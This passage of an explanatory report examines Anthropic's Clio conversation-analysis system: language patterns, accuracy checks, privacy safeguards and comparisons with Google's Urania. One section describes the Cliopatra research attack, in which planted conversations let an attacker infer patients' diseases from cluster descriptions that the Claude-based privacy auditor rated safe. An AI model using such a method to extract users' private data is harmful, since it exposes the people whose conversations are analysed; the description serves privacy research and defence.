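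The study also found that language varied with the kind of request. In India, 88.6% of conversations where people asked for a task to be done were in English, compared with 68.7% of those where they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. In Pakistan, the shares were 86.7% and 73.9%. Language-detection software struggles with Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, so the exact shares are uncertain. But if Claude users are at all similar, Clio's English conversations include many from South Asia, and its Hindi and Urdu conversations are a skewed sample of what people there ask.

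Most of that gap came from differences in topic. Within a single topic, the typical difference in language between expressive conversations and the rest was only 0.8 percentage points. One exception was casual greetings in Nigeria, where English made up 50.6% of expressive conversations and 90.2% of the others.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) also compares languages, but it measures the values Claude expresses in its answers and controls for what users asked about. For example, Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic.

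## How the method's accuracy and privacy were checked

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by having people review samples of its output and by running it on conversations that Claude had written on topics the researchers knew in advance. To test privacy, they had a Claude model look for identifying details at each stage.

### Human review

Reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them. Half were chosen at random from Claude.ai, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged the other half as possibly harmful. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones.

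With samples this small, the true rates could be several points higher or lower. Finding 93 accurate summaries in 100 random conversations is compatible with a true rate from roughly 86% to 97%. If the true rate were 86%, a sample of 100 would contain 93 or more accurate summaries only about 2% of the time. If it were 97%, a sample would contain 93 or fewer about 3% of the time. The difference between seven errors in the random conversations and two in the flagged ones could easily be chance.

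The most common problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the requests. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, so the published shares may be too low for side tasks, such as a quick translation in the middle of writing a report. The effect on the broad picture is probably small, because Handa and colleagues got similar results when they let Claude assign up to three work tasks to each conversation instead of one.

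Reviewers also checked 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters. Among clusters of random conversations, 99% had accurate titles. Across all the clusters, an average of 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong, and many of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Among the broader clusters one level up, 95% of the titles for random conversations were accurate.

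This review is better evidence for the names of Clio's clusters than for their sizes, because it would catch conversations that didn't belong in a cluster but not similar ones that Clio had put elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people asked for help with a CV, and Clio put 500 of those conversations in a CV cluster and the rest in clusters about editing and job interviews. The CV cluster could pass the review without an error and still be half the size it should be.

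### Conversations with known topics

The synthetic test covered the whole pipeline at once. Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude divided these into narrower subjects, wrote user requests of varying length and tone, and continued each conversation as if with a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations, divided evenly among 15 languages.

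Clio summarised and clustered the conversations as usual. It then assigned each cluster to one of 20 broader categories that the researchers had supplied, instead of creating its own. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set of conversations about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's reluctance to engage with such topics made it worse at both writing and sorting these conversations. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

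Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. It was 95.0% in Spanish, 94.4% in Japanese and 94.2% in Mandarin. These differences may be due to chance. Even if Clio were equally accurate in all 15 languages, testing about 1,300 conversations in each would typically produce a gap of about 2.3 points between the best and worst results. The measured gap was 2.7 points.

An error rate of 6% would hardly change the table of tasks. If the misplaced conversations were spread evenly over 20 categories, a category with a true share of 10.4% would be reported as about 10.1%. How Clio chooses the categories is a bigger source of uncertainty, which the test didn't measure because Clio already had the correct categories.

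Tamkin and colleagues also let Clio create its own categories for the synthetic conversations, as it had for the published table. They judged the results only qualitatively and found them sensible overall. Most software questions went into a software category. But many conversations about geopolitics went into one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", and discussions of books were split between a literature category and one about politics, culture and society. Anyone who estimated interest in geopolitics from the category names would have underestimated it.

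The synthetic conversations were probably also easier to sort than real ones, since each began with a single narrow subject. Because Claude both wrote and summarised them, the test could miss errors caused by the way people write. Claude's own prose may be easier for it to summarise than a message like "how can solve gpu consume".

Anthropic now warns that two runs of Clio on the same data will produce different clusters, and that differences in cluster size can be due to this randomness. To measure how common something is, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using Clio's clusters to see what each category contains. Tamkin and colleagues don't estimate how much the October 2024 shares would change in a second run. Small gaps in the table, such as 7.2% for academic research and 7.1% for education, are therefore very weak evidence that one use is more common than another.

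The accuracy of the language ratios is less well tested than that of the task shares. The 94% figure is for 20 broad categories, while the ratios describe narrow clusters. Tamkin and colleagues did not test whether conversations on the same narrow topic end up in the same cluster regardless of language, so it is unknown how much overlapping clusters distort the ratios.

The researchers checked the language labels with two software packages that recognise the names of languages. This check could catch a label that isn't a language, but not a Portuguese conversation labelled as Spanish.

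### Sorting by occupation

To check the sorting into O\*NET's work tasks, Handa and colleagues reviewed 150 conversations by hand. They judged the assigned category acceptable in 95.3% of them at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for individual tasks. With a sample this small, the true rate for individual tasks could be from about 80% to 91%.

The shares of whole occupational groups are probably more accurate than that, because a conversation matched to the wrong programming task still counts toward computing. For individual tasks, "acceptable" is a lenient standard. The two error-correction tasks whose shares moved in opposite directions in 2025 are nearly identical. A reviewer could accept either one, so the check wouldn't show whether Claude had started choosing one more often.

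The 150 conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the researchers to read those conversations. They weren't a random sample, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they probably differ from ordinary use. It isn't obvious whether that would make them easier or harder to sort.

### The privacy safeguards

Clio has four safeguards to keep users' private information out of its results:

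1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. In the first Economic Index report, the minimums for each task were 15 conversations and five accounts.
3. The model that names and describes clusters also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. A privacy auditor, which is another prompted Claude model, reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster that could identify someone.

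The auditor scores text from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Tamkin and colleagues count text that scores 1 or 2 as private. Their definition includes small groups and organisations, so a request that names the user's start-up scores 2. An email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, which is acceptable because it could have come from any of several thousand people.

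By this measure, about 10% of raw conversations and 1.5% of summaries contained private information. The auditor found none in the cluster descriptions, and nearly all of them scored 5.

The size of this test is unclear. Tamkin and colleagues say in their text that they used 5,000 conversations, but their table of runs gives 25,000. The difference matters because the last stage was checked by cluster, and there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the researchers' cost estimate, the auditor read either 50 descriptions or 250. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, while finding none in 250 lowers that limit to about 1.2%. A large run has thousands of clusters, so even a rate of 1% could mean dozens of descriptions with private information.

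The researchers used the auditor both as the final safeguard and to measure privacy, so any private information it tended to miss would also go uncounted in the results. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which they had edited to include invented private information such as names, addresses and financial details. It classified 98% correctly. But a description can identify someone through a combination of ordinary facts, which is harder to spot than a name.

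### Leaks from a copy of Clio

In March 2026, *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz) showed that an attacker could extract private information from a copy of Clio. The researchers built the copy themselves and gave it synthetic medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. They assumed the attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant conversations in the data. When the copy used Claude models, the attacker could work out the patient's disease from the cluster descriptions in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone.

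The auditor didn't catch the leaks. Across four families of models, 163 cluster descriptions revealed a patient's disease. The auditor marked none of them as private and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that age and gender were common information.

The attack worked less well on larger datasets. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients whose disease the attacker could identify with confidence fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Clio's task table used a million conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect every user.

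They reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible an attack would be, and described improvements it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details. In August 2026 Anthropic argued publicly that planting conversations is possible but impractical, because it publishes the sampling dates only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review.

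Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from a set of cluster descriptions. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider attackers who know a study's design in advance, such as the outside researchers involved or people they know. The audit also covered only attackers who work from published data, so it didn't test planted conversations. The risk in a real run remains uncertain because Annamalai and colleagues tested planted conversations only on a smaller copy, and the Imperial team tested real results without them.

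### Formal guarantees and what they cost

Clio does not provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio's detailed text descriptions make such a guarantee difficult to apply.

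Unlike Clio, Google's Urania system (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal privacy guarantee. It adds random noise to the clustering and to the counts, and describes each cluster using only its most common keywords from a fixed list, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a language model noticing private details.

Stronger privacy made the results less detailed. As Liu and colleagues tightened the privacy setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. By their measure, the share of a simplified Clio's topics that Urania also captured fell from 72% to 8%. The descriptions also became vaguer. When somebody asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio placed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

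A model comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62–70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more bothered by the missing detail. Narrow findings, such as the Japanese interest in elder care, would probably be among the first to disappear under a strict privacy setting.

Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations, so a person who discusses the same illness in dozens of chats has weaker protection.

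Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. At that setting, the formal guarantee allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 70 billion, so almost all the protection came from the practical effect of the noise rather than the guarantee. Kairouz co-wrote both Urania and the attack paper.

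Google has since applied Urania to people's requests to Nano Banana, its image generator (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

Newer methods recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which analysts first list the questions they want to answer. The system then produces an artificial table with statistics similar to those of the real conversations. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those from the best earlier private method. Questions about long sequences of changing topics were still difficult.

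### Studies by outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about a set of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May.

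The groups had considerable freedom to choose their questions and draw their own conclusions. Their contracts let them publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy.

But Anthropic controlled the data. It chose partners it already knew, drew the samples, ran the analysis on its own servers and reviewed every cluster before sharing the results. It redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study. It also left out all the results for one of Oxford's questions, because it strongly suspected that a wording mistake had produced misleading descriptions.

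The wording problem affected other questions too. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude data, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the Claude conversations. Clio's results on synthetic conversations also call for caution, because good performance on one kind of conversation may not carry over to another.

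In the pilot, Stanford studied how people collaborate with Claude, Oxford studied how they feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. All the groups relied on Anthropic's samples and Claude's labels, and none set out to reproduce the task shares or language ratios from 2024, so the pilot wasn't an independent replication of those findings.

METR had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with the times developers had taken in an earlier study. No group checked Claude's judgments about the topics of Claude.ai conversations against outside data.
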